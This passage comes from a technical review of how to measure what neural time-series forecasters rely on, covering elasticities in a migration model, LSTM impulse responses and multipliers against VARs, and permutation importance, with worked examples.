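If $\nu = 2$, a 1 percent change in the input changes the flow by about 2 percent. The bars denote the absolute value, so positive and negative effects can't cancel in an average, but the result doesn't show whether a higher input raises or lowers migration.

Gaskin and Abel report the mean and standard deviation of $\nu$ for each continuous covariate. On average, the flows were most sensitive to life expectancy and mortality, which they suggest is presumably because these stand in for a country's quality of life. GDP per person ranked highest among the economic inputs. Religious similarity ranked above linguistic similarity, and conflict and refugee data came last. Inputs with only two values, such as EU membership, have no elasticity because they can't change by 1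 percent. An analyst would instead switch the value from 0 to 1 and record the response.

Elasticities are useful because they do not depend on the unit of measurement. Expressing GDP in thousands of dollars makes the slope a thousand times larger and the value a thousand times smaller, so their product stays the same. Elasticities also show how errors in the data affect the estimates. If the GDP figure for Western Sahara is 10 percent too high and the elasticity is 0.3, the estimated flow is off by about 3 percent.

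An elasticity depends on where the input's scale has its zero. If GDP growth is recorded as 2 percent, a relative change of 1 percent moves it to 2.02. An economist could also record the same growth as an index of 102, meaning 102 percent of last year's GDP, and a relative change of 1 percent would then move it to 103.02. This change is 51 times as large, so the elasticity is too, although the network and the data are the same. The problem doesn't arise for quantities with a natural zero, like population or trade, but a growth rate's place in a ranking by elasticity depends partly on how it is recorded.

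### Why life expectancy may come first

A 1 percent change is large compared with the variation between countries for some inputs and tiny for others. Life expectancy varies by tens of percent between countries, while GDP per person varies by a factor of more than a hundred. Let $\beta$ be the change in $\log T$ when an input moves by one standard deviation, and suppose the response is roughly linear. For an input with value $x$ and standard deviation $s$, the elasticity is $|\beta|\,x/s$. If the network responds to the logarithm of the input, the elasticity is $|\beta|$ divided by the standard deviation of the logarithm.

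The next table uses round numbers, chosen for illustration, and gives all three inputs the same $\beta$ of 0.5.

| Input | Typical value | Standard deviation | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 70 years | 9 years | 3.9 |
| Death rate | 8 per 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 | 1.3 |
| GDP per person | any | 1.5 (in logarithms) | 0.33 |

This imaginary network responds equally to the usual variation in each input, yet life expectancy has almost twelve times the elasticity of GDP. The order matches the preprint's, which puts life expectancy and mortality above GDP. So we can't tell from the ranking alone whether the real network depends more on life expectancy or whether a 1 percent change in life expectancy is just larger relative to its usual variation.

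The way the inputs enter the network adds a further twist. Before training, Gaskin and Abel passed most inputs through

$$\psi_\lambda(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\frac{(|x|+1)^\lambda - 1}{\lambda},$$

with a separate $\lambda$ for each, to make their distributions closer to a normal curve. They then rescaled the results to mean 0 and variance 1. When $\lambda$ is near 0 the formula is close to a logarithm, as it is for GDP per person (0.021) and conflict deaths (−0.038). Life expectancy has a $\lambda$ of 3.529, which stretches the upper end of the scale: one more year counts more than three times as much at 80 as at 50.

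The elasticities refer to the raw inputs, not the transformed ones. Gaskin and Abel used the chain rule to get from one to the other. With the rescaling written out, it gives

$$\nu = \left|\frac{\partial \log T}{\partial \tilde x}\right| \cdot \frac{(|x|+1)^{\lambda-1}}{s_\psi}\cdot |x|,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the number that enters the network and $s_\psi$ is the standard deviation of the transformed series. Even if the slope in the first factor were the same for every country, the elasticity for life expectancy would be about five times as high at 80 years as at 50.

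To compare reliance across inputs, an analyst needs only the first factor, the slope with respect to $\tilde x$. Since $\tilde x$ has variance 1, this slope is already the response per standard deviation. A ranking of covariates is more trustworthy if it holds for both measures.

### Zeros, crises and averages

Conflict deaths have the opposite problem. Suppose the network has learned

$$\log T = 0.5\,\log(1 + d) + \text{other terms},$$

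where $d$ is the number of conflict deaths in the country of origin. A war with 1,000 deaths multiplies emigration by $\sqrt{1001}$, or about 32. The elasticity in that year is $0.5 \times 1000/1001$, which is almost exactly 0.5. In a year of peace $d$ is 0, so the elasticity is 0, even though the slope is at its steepest there. If 95 percent of country-years are peaceful, the average elasticity is 0.025.

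An input with an elasticity of 0.1 everywhere would rank four times as high, but raising it by half would increase the flow by only 4 percent. The average elasticity correctly describes the effect of 1 percent changes in typical years. It is a poor guide to how the network responds when a war breaks out, which is what Gaskin and Abel included conflict data to capture.

Refugee stocks are also zero for many pairs of countries, and they overlap with migrant stocks, another input. The UN refugee agency classifies all South Sudanese migrants in Ethiopia as refugees, so the two stocks count the same people for that pair. A network could respond to the arrival of refugees mainly through the migrant stock, and so show a low elasticity for the refugee data.

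Averaging over corridors can hide a crisis even where the input is not zero. With 230 countries and regions there are 52,670 corridors, and most carry few people. Imagine 99 corridors with 100 migrants each and one with 90,100. If an input has an elasticity of 0.5 in the large corridor and 0 in the others, the plain average is 0.005. Yet a 1 percent rise in the input would change total migration by 0.45 percent. When all the effects have the same sign, the elasticity of the total is the average weighted by flow:

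$$\nu_{\text{total}} = \sum_c \frac{T_c}{\sum_{c'} T_{c'}}\,\nu_c .$$

The plain average describes the typical corridor, and the weighted average describes the typical migrant. For conflict, it would help to report either average separately for country-years with more than, say, 1,000 deaths. A more direct test is to set South Sudan's conflict deaths to zero from 2013, when civil war drove many people into Ethiopia, and rerun the network.

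A high elasticity also does not show that an input accounts for the trend in migration, because the input's contribution depends on how far it moved. An input with an elasticity of 2 that rises by 5 percent adds about 10 percent to the flow, while one with an elasticity of 0.3 that doubles adds 23 percent. In LSE's *Global migration per year has nearly tripled since 2000*, a university announcement of the study, Abel says that the rise "appears to be driven by" demographic shifts and economic development rather than isolated crises. The elasticities would be weak support for this claim, and whether a network's response reveals a cause is a separate question.

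### Thresholds and saturation

A derivative describes the network at one point. The response to a larger change, from $x_0$ to $x_1$, adds up the slopes all the way along:

$$\log T(x_1) - \log T(x_0) = \int_{x_0}^{x_1} \frac{\partial \log T}{\partial x}\,dx .$$

One elasticity is enough to describe the model's response to an input if the slope is roughly constant. Otherwise, the elasticity at the starting point can be badly wrong for the input's range as a whole.

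Consider a threshold. People may put up with scattered violence and leave in large numbers once it passes a certain level, which a network could represent as

$$\log T = \frac{3}{1 + e^{-(d-1000)/50}} + \text{other terms}.$$

Going from 0 to 2,000 deaths adds 3 to the logarithm and so multiplies the flow by 20. The elasticity is practically zero at both ends but 15 at exactly 1,000 deaths. An average over country-years therefore depends mostly on how many of them lie near the threshold, and if none did, the network would appear to ignore conflict. Elasticities are worst at finding threshold effects, which Gaskin and Abel count among the things that deep learning can capture.

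Saturation hides reliance in a similar way. If an input enters as $\tanh(x)$ and $x$ is 3, the slope is about 0.01 and the elasticity 0.03, so small changes in the input barely affect the flow. Setting the input to 0 would still cut the flow by 63 percent.

The slopes themselves may also be unreliable, because training rewards a network for accurate values, not accurate slopes. Adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01, which no test of accuracy would detect, but it changes the slope by up to 1. Trained networks are usually much smoother than this, but two that fit equally well can still differ far more in their slopes than in their estimates, especially where data are scarce, as they are for large wars.

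Gaskin and Abel could check this with the artificial data they used to choose the network's design. They generated flows for 30 countries over 10 years from the formula $T = 100\,\exp(\alpha \cdot \tilde x)$, with random coefficients $\alpha$, so the correct slope of $\log T$ for each input is its coefficient. The preprint and its supplement report how well networks recovered the flows, but not whether they recovered the slopes.

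Responses to changes of several sizes are therefore worth computing alongside the derivative. A shift of 1 percent, a shift of one standard deviation and a move to the input's lowest recorded value would together reveal most thresholds and saturated inputs. Computing them takes only a few more runs of the network.

### Derivatives at each lag

The preprint defines the elasticity using the function $u$, which covers a single year. The elasticity therefore measures how a year's covariates affect that year's flow, with the hidden state and the migrant stocks held fixed. It omits the effect of earlier years, although a recurrent network was chosen for its memory.

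A simplified version shows how much this can leave out. Let

$$\log T_t = 0.2\,x_t + z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = 0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,x_t .$$

The derivative of $\log T$ with respect to this year's input is 0.2. For the input $k$ years earlier it is $0.1 \times 0.9^{\,k-1}$, which gives 0.1 for last year and 0.09 for the year before. The derivatives for all earlier years add up to 1, so if the input rises by one unit and stays there, $\log T$ eventually rises by 1.2, six times the immediate effect. Counting the earlier years would increase the measured effect most for inputs that change slowly and permanently, such as life expectancy. A brief conflict would have only a small effect in any one later year.

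The derivatives by lag also measure how long an input keeps affecting a model's output. In the example, the seven most recent past years account for just over half of the delayed effect. A 2026 study uses derivatives at each lag for the same purpose in an LSTM emulator of marine biogeochemistry, a network that imitates a simulation of the sea's chemical and biological cycles. The migration elasticities, by contrast, compare inputs within one year.

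Lagged derivatives are just as local as elasticities. Because an LSTM's gates depend on the data, the same network may have a long memory in a calm period and a short one after a sudden change. A derivative near zero at a lag of ten years means that a slightly different value ten years ago would have barely changed the output, but a much larger difference might still have altered it.

<!-- Note to editor: the question of whether the repository copy of the Nature article may be used was still open, so this section draws on the preprint and its supplement only, and the comparison between versions is missing. No page on the marine emulator was supplied; its one sentence rests on the section brief. -->

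## Shocking one series and following the forecast forward

An elasticity measures the effect of a small change on a single year's output. Economists more often ask how a sizeable change spreads over time, such as how a jump in GDP growth this quarter affects unemployment, wages and prices over the next three years. Their usual tool is the *impulse response* of a linear model. *Shock Propagation in LSTM Multivariate Time Series Systems* (Chan-Lau and Quach, 2025), a working paper from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, adapts it to an LSTM.

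### Impulse responses in a linear model

The linear model is the *vector autoregression*, or VAR, which predicts each series from recent values of all the series. With one lag, and every series measured as a deviation from its mean, it is

$$y_t = A\,y_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where $y_t$ lists the values of the series at time $t$, $A$ is a matrix of coefficients, and $e_t$ holds the errors, the part of each series that the past does not predict. A VAR forecasts further ahead by running on its own predictions, so adding a shock $d$ to the values at time $t$ changes the forecast for $h$ steps later by $A^h d$.

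Take GDP growth $g$ and the unemployment rate $u$, both in standard deviations, and suppose that

$$g_{t+1} = 0.5\,g_t - 0.2\,u_t, \qquad u_{t+1} = -0.3\,g_t + 0.6\,u_t .$$

If we raise $g$ by 1 and leave $u$ unchanged, the forecast for the next quarter is 0.5 higher for $g$ and 0.3 lower for $u$. One quarter later, the effects are 0.31 and −0.33, so the effect on unemployment is still growing while the effect on GDP fades.

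Gouriéroux and Lee (2025), in *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models*, point out that one curve completely describes a linear model's response to a shock. The response is the same in a boom and a slump, is proportional to the size of the shock, and does not depend on later shocks. These properties do not hold in general for nonlinear models. Chan-Lau and Quach see this as the appeal of nonlinear models, since a bad shock may do more damage in a recession.

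In a linear model, changing an error has the same effect as changing the latest observed value directly. In *Nonlinear Dynamic Structures*, Gallant, Rossi and Tauchen (1990) used this equivalence to extend impulse responses to nonlinear models, which may have no separate error term to change. They altered the latest observed values and compared the resulting forecasts. In daily US stock market data from 1928 to 1987, a price shock raised trading volume the next day and lowered it on later days.

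### The LSTM multiplier

Chan-Lau and Quach do the same with an LSTM as the forecaster. Their *LSTM multiplier* at horizon $s$ is

$$M(s, d) = \hat x^{\,d}_{t+s} - \hat x_{t+s},$$

the forecast with the shock minus the forecast without it. The steps are:

1. Give the LSTM a real window of eight quarters ending at time $t$, and let it predict all the series for the next quarter.
2. Add the prediction to the end of the window, drop the oldest quarter, and predict again. Continue for 12 quarters.
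3. Go back to the original window, add one standard deviation to one series in the last quarter, leave everything else as it was, and repeat the 12 predictions.
4. Subtract the two forecasts at each horizon.

This is called running the network in a *closed loop*. From the ninth prediction on, the window contains no real data. Chan-Lau and Quach also reset the hidden state and the memory cell to zero before each prediction, so the shock can affect later forecasts only through the eight quarters in the window.

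Chan-Lau and Quach use six quarterly US series from 1985 to 2024: real GDP, the unemployment rate, wages, import prices, the money supply (M2, cash and most bank deposits) and the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). They convert each series to year-over-year growth rates and rescale it to mean 0 and variance 1. Because the response depends on the window, they compute it for starting dates throughout the record and report the median and interquartile range (the middle half of the responses). The responses 12 quarters after a GDP shock varied considerably with the starting date.

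### Forecast accuracy

Chan-Lau and Quach compared the LSTM with a VAR, fitting both on data up to about 2015 and testing them on later data. They also fitted both models to a monthly data set that included the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the US central bank steers. The table gives the RMSE of one-step-ahead forecasts over the whole test period, in standard deviations of each series.

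| Quarterly series | LSTM | VAR | Monthly series | LSTM | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 1.38 | 2.03 | Industrial production | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| Unemployment | 1.59 | 4.01 | Federal funds rate | 0.123 | 0.067 |
| Wages | 0.46 | 0.86 | Dollar index | 0.358 | 0.371 |
| Import prices | 0.67 | 3.10 | Commodity prices | 0.341 | 0.225 |
| Money supply | 0.97 | 1.65 | Money supply | 0.407 | 0.274 |
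| PCE prices | 0.46 | 2.21 | PCE prices | 0.254 | 0.213 |

The LSTM was clearly better on quarterly data, mostly because the VAR forecast poorly during and after the pandemic. From 2015 to 2019, the VAR's errors were 33 to 68 percent higher than the LSTM's for five of the series and slightly lower for wages. The monthly results were mixed, although Chan-Lau and Quach describe the LSTM as slightly worse throughout. The LSTM was marginally ahead on industrial production and the dollar, but its error for the federal funds rate was nearly double the VAR's.

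The quarterly VAR was also a weak baseline. With eight lags of six series and a constant, each of its equations has 49 coefficients, and the training data cover at most 124 quarters. Chen and Wang (2026) note in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that the number of coefficients in a VAR grows quickly as series and lags are added, so estimating them reliably from limited data requires restrictions, such as shrinking the coefficients. The monthly VAR held up better, perhaps partly because it had about 4.4 observations per coefficient, compared with 2.5 for the quarterly one.

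Chan-Lau and Quach suggest that the LSTM's multiplier could be more accurate because the LSTM forecasts better. However, they compared forecasts one step ahead from real windows, while the multiplier depends on forecasts up to 12 steps ahead, half of them from a window that never occurred.

### Money and wages after a GDP shock

Most of the median responses to a GDP shock look sensible. GDP growth and import prices rise, and unemployment falls. The effect on GDP growth fades by the end of the sixth quarter. The PCE series also rises, which Chan-Lau and Quach attribute to people spending more, although their data section defines the series as a price index.

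Two responses are odd. The money supply falls after the shock, and wages fall before they rise. In the VAR, both go up.

Chan-Lau and Quach offer economic explanations. A central bank may tighten policy to keep a growing economy from overheating, or it may reduce the money supply in response to people hoarding money. More people may look for work when the economy picks up, which would hold wages down for a while. These explanations are possible, but the quarterly data contain neither an interest rate nor a measure of labour supply, so the LSTM could have learned such mechanisms only from their effects on the six series.

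The shock may also have pushed the LSTM into states that never occurred in training. Annual growth rates in consecutive quarters share three of their four quarterly changes, so if those changes were independent, the typical move from one quarter to the next would be 0.71 standard deviations. A jump of one standard deviation is therefore large but not extraordinary. It is much rarer for GDP growth to jump that far while unemployment, import prices and everything else stay exactly where they were. A network with 84 hidden units and six series has about 31,000 weights, and very different settings of those weights could fit about 120 quarters equally well but give different forecasts in a case like this.

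An analyst could separate the two explanations by measuring how far each shocked window lies from the nearest training window, and comparing that with the same distance for real windows left out of training. The windows later in the loop need the same check. If the money supply also falls for starting dates where the shocked windows resemble real ones, the LSTM probably learned the pattern from the data. If it falls only where the shocked windows are unlike real ones, extrapolation is the better explanation. Retraining the LSTM from several sets of random initial weights would also help, because the resulting forecasts tend to differ where there is little relevant training data.

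Even a fall that survived these checks would show only that money growth tends to slow after GDP growth rises. It would not confirm the story about the central bank. The natural way to test that story is to add an interest rate to the inputs and see whether it rises before the money supply falls. The monthly data already include the federal funds rate, but Chan-Lau and Quach publish responses only for the quarterly model.

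### Moving one series alone

Chan-Lau and Quach consider it a significant advantage that their method needs no assumptions about which series affects which. A VAR normally needs them because its errors are correlated. For example, in a quarter when GDP growth is above its forecast, unemployment is usually below its own. As Chen and Wang put it, an error in one variable alone "is not yet a well-defined structural experiment".

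The traditional solution is to rank the series. A shock to one series can then affect that series and those ranked below it within the same quarter, but not those ranked above it. The ranking is a causal assumption, and changing it can greatly change the results.

The multiplier avoids the ranking by moving one series and holding the others fixed in the quarter of the shock. In a linear model, this is the same as ranking the shocked series last, since a shock to the last series moves no other series in that quarter. Shocking all six series therefore puts each one last in turn. Shocking GDP means assuming that unemployment doesn't react to GDP within the quarter, and shocking unemployment means assuming the reverse. All six assumptions can hold together only if the errors are uncorrelated.

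An analyst can move one series in a VAR and follow the forecast without a ranking, as in the example with $g$ and $u$, just as with the LSTM. In either model, the analyst needs further assumptions to interpret the response as the effect of an economic event.

Chan-Lau and Quach concede that they gain this advantage "at the expense of ignoring economic causality", and they compare the method to scenario analysis, which seems right. The multiplier describes how the LSTM's forecast would change if the latest GDP figure were one standard deviation higher and every other figure were the same. That scenario could be realistic after a statistical revision to GDP, but it is much less realistic for a boom.

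Gallant and colleagues warned in 1990 that moving one variable without adjusting the others may be unrepresentative. They proposed setting the other variables to their predicted values given the first, or choosing typical shocks by eye from a scatter plot of the data. The scatter plot works for two or three series but not for six.

### Generalised impulse responses

In 1996 Koop, Pesaran and Potter developed a method that adjusts the other series automatically. Lanne and Nyberg (2014), in *Generalized Forecast Error Variance Decomposition for Linear and Nonlinear Multivariate Models*, write their *generalised impulse response* as

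$$GI(h, \delta, \omega) = \mathbb{E}\big[y_{t+h} \mid e_{i,t} = \delta,\; \omega\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[y_{t+h} \mid \omega\big],$$

where $\omega$ is the history up to time $t-1$, and $\delta$ is the size of the error in series $i$ at time $t$. The formula compares what the model expects after an error of that size with what it expects from the history alone. The other errors at time $t$ are not held at zero. They take the values that usually accompany $\delta$.

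Suppose the errors in GDP growth and unemployment are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of −0.6. An error of 1 in GDP growth then comes with an average error of −0.6 in unemployment. Feeding both errors into the same model as in the earlier example lowers next quarter's unemployment forecast by 0.66, more than twice the drop of 0.30 when GDP growth moves alone.

The generalised response also treats the future differently. Chan-Lau and Quach take the closed-loop forecast, which runs on its own predictions, as the expected value of each series. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer (2025) explain in *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* that this fails in a nonlinear model because the forecast sets all later errors to zero, and the path without errors is generally not the average path.

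An example with a threshold shows the difference. Let $y_{t+1} = y_t + e$, where $e$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome two steps ahead be $y_{t+1}$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the series starts at $y_t = -1$ and receives a shock of 0.5. With $e$ set to zero, the outcome is 0 with or without the shock, so the response is zero. Averaged over $e$, the outcome is 0.08 without the shock and 0.20 with it. The expected response is just over 0.11, because the shock makes the series more likely to cross the threshold.

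Potter (1998), in *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions*, gives another reason not to set later errors to zero. Without those errors, a small change in a nonlinear model's parameters can switch its long-run behaviour from settling at one value to chaos, and analysts never know the parameters exactly.

The remedy is simulation. For an LSTM, the analyst would:

1. Collect the errors of its forecasts one step ahead, keeping the errors of all series in the same quarter together.
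2. Choose a history, and draw the other series' errors from values that are plausible given the chosen error $\delta$.
3. Run the LSTM forward, adding randomly drawn errors to its prediction at every step, and average over many runs.
4. Do the same without fixing the error at $\delta$, and subtract.

This takes far more computing than the multiplier. Lanne and Nyberg's small model of US output growth and interest rates had only 154 histories, but they combined each with 1,000 shocks and used 1,000 simulated runs to compute the expectations. Step 2 also requires an assumption about the errors' distribution, because only a few errors in a record of 120 quarters will be close to any chosen $\delta$.

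A generalised response describes a more typical event than the multiplier does, but it still does not isolate a cause. Lanne and Nyberg describe each shock as a shock to one equation, without economic meaning. Pesaran and Shin (1998), in *Generalised Impulse Response Analysis in Linear Multivariate Models*, showed that in a VAR the method gives the same answer whatever the order of the series. Kim (2014), in *Generalized Impulse Response Analysis*, replies that it does so by treating every series as if it came first in the order. These assumptions contradict each other unless the errors are uncorrelated.

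Kim shows that the choice can reverse the result. In US data from 1948 to 2008, the generalised response showed GDP falling significantly for over a year after a rise in the government's share of spending, while a conventional ranking showed it rising significantly for about a year.

A more flexible model does not solve this problem. Gouriéroux and Lee prove that with two or more series, many different sets of shocks are consistent with the same nonlinear model unless the analyst adds restrictions. Virolainen (2026) adds such restrictions in *A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis*. He assumes that the underlying shocks are independent of each other given an index of economic uncertainty, and that their spread and shape change with that index in a specified way. These assumptions are enough to recover the shocks, apart from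 their order and sign, and a neural network then estimates how the shocks affect the economy. Using data on US oil prices and industrial production, he found somewhat stronger effects for negative oil price shocks than for positive ones, and stronger effects when recent production growth was low. If the assumptions hold, there is better reason to attribute these responses to oil shocks than there would be for a multiplier.

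### A chaotic system with a known response

With economic data, nobody can observe what would have happened without the shock. Cabanilla and Go (2019), in *Forecasting, Causality, and Impulse Response with Neural Vector Autoregressions*, therefore tested a neural forecaster on an artificial system, where they could run the equations again from a shocked value. The system was

$$X_t = X_{t-1}\,(3.8 - 3.8\,X_{t-1} - 0.02\,Y_{t-1}),$$
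$$Y_t = Y_{t-1}\,(3.5 - 3.5\,Y_{t-1} - 0.1\,X_{t-1}).$$

The system is chaotic, so tiny differences eventually grow large. Cabanilla and Go trained their network on 850 steps, added 0.1 to $Y$ at the last step, and ran the network in a closed loop for 20 more steps with and without the shock. The true response of $X$ stayed near zero for about ten steps and then diverged drastically. The network's response stayed near zero throughout, and so did a VAR's.

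The equations show why this is difficult. Since $X$ is never above 1, a change of 0.1 in $Y$ alters the next value of $X$ by at most 0.002. If the difference then grows by half at each step, it takes about ten steps to reach 0.1. A network has to learn a very weak link between the series and also amplify small differences at the right rate. Cabanilla and Go suggest that models trained on a single path tend to be too stable, so disturbances die out. They propose adding random noise to the system itself while generating the training data, so that the network can learn how the system reacts to shocks, but they did not test this.

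The network failed this test even though it forecast $X$ well. Over ten steps, its RMSE for $X$ was 0.087, compared with 0.293 for the VAR. It also used $Y$, since its error over 20 steps was 0.136, compared with 0.177 for a version trained on $X$ alone. An analyst who saw only the flat response would have wrongly concluded that $Y$ hardly matters for $X$. The test involved a single shock at a single date, so it can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that a more accurate forecaster does not always give more accurate responses.

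Neural weather models have a similar weakness. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that small errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but that the models had difficulty reproducing the rapid initial growth of very small errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), a version of Pangu-Weather with one-hour time steps came closer to this rapid growth, but shorter steps also made the forecasts less accurate. The same paper cautions against blaming the neural model for every mismatch, because knowledge of how small errors grow comes largely from numerical simulations, which have their own shortcomings.

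## Shuffling, noise and removal: sensitivity measured by forecast error

To find out whether an input series makes forecasts more accurate, analysts usually measure its *permutation importance*, which is how much a trained forecaster's error increases when they apply Breiman's shuffle to that input.

### Three ways to shuffle a series

Suppose the test period contains $N$ windows, each with a known outcome. For input series $j$, the steps are:

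1. Run the forecaster on the real windows and compute the average loss.
2. Put the case numbers 1 to $N$ in a random order $\pi$.
3. In each case $i$, replace the window of series $j$ with the window of the same series from case $\pi(i)$. Keep the other inputs and the true outcome.
4. Run the forecaster again, compute the average loss, and subtract the loss from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random orders and average the results.

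In symbols, one round gives

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i,\, f(x_j^{(\pi(i))}, x_{-j}^{(i)})\big) - L\big(y_i,\, f(x^{(i)})\big)\Big],$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the inputs except $j$. Repetition evens out the luck of individual shuffles, but it can't make up for a short test period. If the period contains a single recession, every input's score in recessions depends on that one.

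This version swaps whole windows between cases. A swapped window keeps its own trend, cycle and short-run memory but loses its connection with the outcome and the other inputs, so the resulting combination of inputs may be impossible. If the series has a weekly cycle, the swapped window may also start on the wrong weekday. Swapping only between windows that start on the same weekday avoids this.

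An analyst can instead shuffle the time steps within each window. This keeps the window's values, and therefore their average and range, but removes the information in their order, such as which value came last, whether the series was rising, and any cycle. An input scores zero if the network uses only its average over the window.

A compromise is to cut the series into blocks and shuffle their order, which keeps neighbouring values within each block together. With hourly data and one-day blocks, this preserves the daily cycle but breaks up a trend over the week.

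The type of shuffle can determine which input ranks as most important. Consider the linear forecaster from the section on random walks, which uses the average of the last two values of input A and the latest change in input B. Suppose each input has variance 1 and a correlation of $0.9^k$ between its values $k$ steps apart. If the outcome is the forecast plus unrelated noise, shuffling raises the mean squared error by these amounts.

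| Shuffle | Input A (level) | Input B (change) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole windows between cases | 1.90 | 0.40 |
| Time steps within the window | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Blocks of two steps within the window | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Swapping windows between cases gives A a level from another period but gives B only another ordinary one-step change. Shuffling the time steps within a window leaves A fairly close to its old level but replaces B's small one-step change with the difference between two values from anywhere in the window.

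### Moving the forecast without raising the error

Suppose the outcome is $y = s + e$, where $s$ is an input and $e$ is noise, and the forecaster outputs $s + 0.3z$. The second input, $z$, is irrelevant to the outcome, but the network learned to weight it because of a coincidence in the training data. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and $s$, $z$ and $e$ are independent.

Replacing $z$ with a fresh draw $z'$ moves the forecast by $0.3(z' - z)$, so the average squared response is 0.18. The forecaster's error changes from $e - 0.3z$ to $e - 0.3z'$, which has the same variance. The forecast is no worse on average, because one irrelevant number has replaced another.

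Other ways of perturbing the inputs give different results:

| Perturbation | Squared response, $s$ | Error increase, $s$ | Squared response, $z$ | Error increase, $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a fresh draw | 2 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Replace with the mean | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Add noise of variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Retrain without it | – | 0.91 | – | −0.09 |

The last row assumes unlimited training data, so a model retrained without $s$ also learns to ignore $z$. Replacing $z$ with its mean shows that the input was increasing the forecast error, but replacing it with a fresh draw does not show this.

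Adding noise to $z$ makes it look useful because the noise is unrelated to the forecaster's existing errors, so the error rises by the average squared change in the forecast.

Some noise experiments train new networks on noisy data instead of perturbing the inputs of a trained network. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of BiLSTM Forecasting Models to Sequence Length*, did this with LSTMs that read the window in both directions to forecast temperature. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to data scaled from 0 to 1, the RMSE rose from 0.049 to 0.094 on daily data, and from about 0.02 to about 0.09 on two hourly data sets. These results show how well such networks learn from noisy data, but they do not show what the original networks relied on.

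### Removing an input and retraining

Retraining without an input tests whether the remaining inputs can replace it. Suppose a network receives two copies of a series $x$ with variance 1 and forecasts their average, and the outcome is $x$ plus noise. Shuffling one copy raises the mean squared error by 0.5. Retraining without that copy does not raise the error, because the other copy has the same information.

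An analyst deciding whether to keep paying for a data series needs to know how accurate the network is when retrained without it. The test on the fixed network is better for predicting what happens if the series arrives corrupted tomorrow. Retraining is also slower, and its result is less precise because two training runs on the same data can differ in accuracy by chance. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping the data sets, horizons, preprocessing, tuning budget and random seeds the same when comparing a model with and without one of its parts. The advice applies equally to removing inputs.

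Removal sometimes improves the forecasts, as it does with $z$. Hidalgo, Sandubete and García-García (2025), in *Explainable Prediction of Economic Time Series Using IMFs and Neural Networks*, split the share prices of NVIDIA and Apple into eight or nine components, from rapid oscillations to the long-term trend, and used these as inputs. Removing the fastest ones improved accuracy. However, they split each series into components before dividing it into training and validation data, so a component's past values could already reflect later prices. The improvement may therefore not carry over to real forecasting.

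### Four methods on S&P 500 forecasters

An early comparison of perturbation methods on recurrent forecasters comes from Freeborough (2022), in *Investigating explainablity methods in recurrent neural network architectures for financial time-series data*, a thesis whose main results also appeared in an article with van Zyl. Freeborough trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM with fewer gates) on daily data for the S&P 500 share index from 1984 to 2021. The networks received 92 days of opening, closing, adjusted closing, highest and lowest prices and trading volume, and predicted the closing price seven days ahead. All three were about equally accurate. Freeborough then applied four methods:

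- *Ablation* replaced a single value with the average of the values before it.
- *Added noise* changed all the inputs on one day by 1 percent. In the published algorithm the change is always exactly 1 percent of the value, so it is a small shock and not random noise.
- *Permutation* replaced each value of one series with a randomly chosen earlier value, and repeated this 300 times.
- *Integrated gradients* added up the network's slopes along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

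The last few days of the window mattered most under all the methods. Volume mattered least under ablation, permutation and integrated gradients. In the permutation test, volume accounted for 1.7 to 4.7 percent of the total effect, depending on the network, compared with 14 to 24 percent for each of the five price series.

Freeborough calls the measured changes errors, but none of the four methods uses the true price. The three perturbation methods compare the new forecast with the network's original forecast, and the fourth method is integrated gradients. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that these networks responded little to volume, but it does not show that volume was useless for accuracy or that the price series were useful. The five price series overlap heavily, and for a share index the adjusted closing price is normally the same as the closing price. Each series received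 about a fifth of the total, but a network trained without one of them would probably have been just as accurate.

Freeborough also found that permuting all six of the GRU's input series together changed the forecast by 22 percent more than the sum of the changes from permuting each one separately. In a linear network, the combined response is the sum of the separate responses, so its average size cannot exceed the sum of their average sizes. The excess is therefore evidence that the GRU uses some inputs in combination.

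### Three rankings of the inputs to a runoff model

In *A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction*, Saadatfar, Eshghi and Behdani (2026) forecast the daily flow of the Ajichay River in north-west Iran by combining five LSTMs with windows of two to six days. Their model has 17 inputs, including weather data for four elevation zones. They ranked the inputs by three methods, which disagreed: permutation importance, the average size of the model's slopes, and the size of the weights that connect each input to the LSTM gates.

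| Inputs | Permutation | Slopes | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent runoff: 3-day mean, 3-day variability, previous day | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 15, 11, 10 |
| Month (cosine, sine) | 4, 11 | 6, 11 | 7, 14 |
| Snow cover, zones 1 to 4 | 5, 6, 10, 7 | 8, 4, 12, 17 | 12, 9, 16, 7 |
| Precipitation, zones 1 to 4 | 8, 9, 12, 13 | 15, 14, 16, 13 | 1, 13, 6, 8 |
| Temperature, zones 1 to 4 | 16, 17, 14, 15 | 9, 7, 5, 10 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |

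Permutation and slopes rank the same three runoff measures highest. Over all 17 inputs, the rank correlation between the two methods is 0.43, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Gate weights correlate at −0.20 with slopes and −0.54 with permutation, so inputs with large weights tended to matter less when permuted.

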